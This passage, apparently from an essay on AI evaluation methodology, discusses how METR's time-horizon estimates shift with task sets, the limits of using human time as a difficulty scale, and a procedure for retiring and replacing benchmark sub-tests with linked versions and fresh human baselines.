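According to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons, published in March 2025, took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR expanded the set and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. Although the old and new sets shared many tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% (METR, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measurements therefore depended on the choice of tasks, even though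 the unit stayed the same.

The expanded set also soon became too easy to measure newer models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

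METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with new, harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that people would need far longer for these than for the original tasks, and some AI abilities have kept improving exponentially. Horizons of five and 12 hours are roughly comparable even when the tasks have changed, unlike scores on GLUE and Humanity's Last Exam, which have no common scale.

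#### Limits of the time scale

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found a modelling mistake in its own analysis, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

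Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for machines. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and would look the same on a chart of doublings.

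METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and results that software can check. METR says systems do worse on messier tasks. The November update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

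In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a related criticism of attempts to convert Epoch scores into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A conversion that works on tidy software tasks can evidently fail badly on other work, though this isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

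The main limit of time horizons for a graded battery is that human time measures difficulty only where longer tasks are harder. This is often true of programming but much less true of emotional tasks, since a five-minute talk with a grieving friend can be harder than an hour of polite conversation. A time horizon also isn't a percentile, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't show what share of software engineers a system outperforms.

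### A procedure for replacing a sub-test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers set the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they create it. For a battery, the rules could start with a separate trigger for each problem:

- **Saturation.** The leading five systems are indistinguishable when compared item by item, and they score close to the highest mark that a correct answer key allows. If they bunch together at 40%, the designers should wait, because the test may start to separate systems again.
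- **Contamination.** Scores drop on fresh items that the designers wrote to the same specification. The check needs a fair number of items. With 400 old items, 100 new ones and scores of around 80%, only a drop of about nine points or more would stand out from the noise.
- **Faulty items.** Experts find errors in the key. The designers can usually correct or remove those items and rescore the stored answers of both systems and people, without building a new test.
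- **Narrowness.** Systems do well on the sub-test and badly on other tests of the same ability.

If a sub-test is replaced because it was too narrow, the designers should start a new scale and say so, rather than link the new sub-test to the old one. Linking would be less honest because it assumes that both measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty, when the old one didn't measure the intended ability.

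In the other cases, both versions should run side by side for a while, starting when the best system scores perhaps 80% on the old version and can still be measured accurately. Around ten systems of varied ability should take both, with the same harness and number of attempts. The designers should also keep every individual answer, because companies withdraw old models and nobody can retest them afterwards.

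People also need to take both versions. A new sample from the same reference group could do so in one or two sessions, with half starting on the old version so that practice and tiredness affect both versions about equally. If the new items turn out to be three units harder for machines but only half a unit harder for people, the designers need to compute new percentiles instead of converting the old ones. If they can't afford a human sample, they can still publish which tasks each system completed, but should leave out the percentile.

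Each rating should state the version of the sub-test and the year of its human baseline, as in "Reasoning 2.0, 84th percentile of adults tested in 2026". The published record should include both ratings for systems that took both versions. Otherwise, a reader who saw GPT-5's horizon rise by 55% in January 2026 could conclude that OpenAI had improved the model, when only METR's tasks and estimates had changed.
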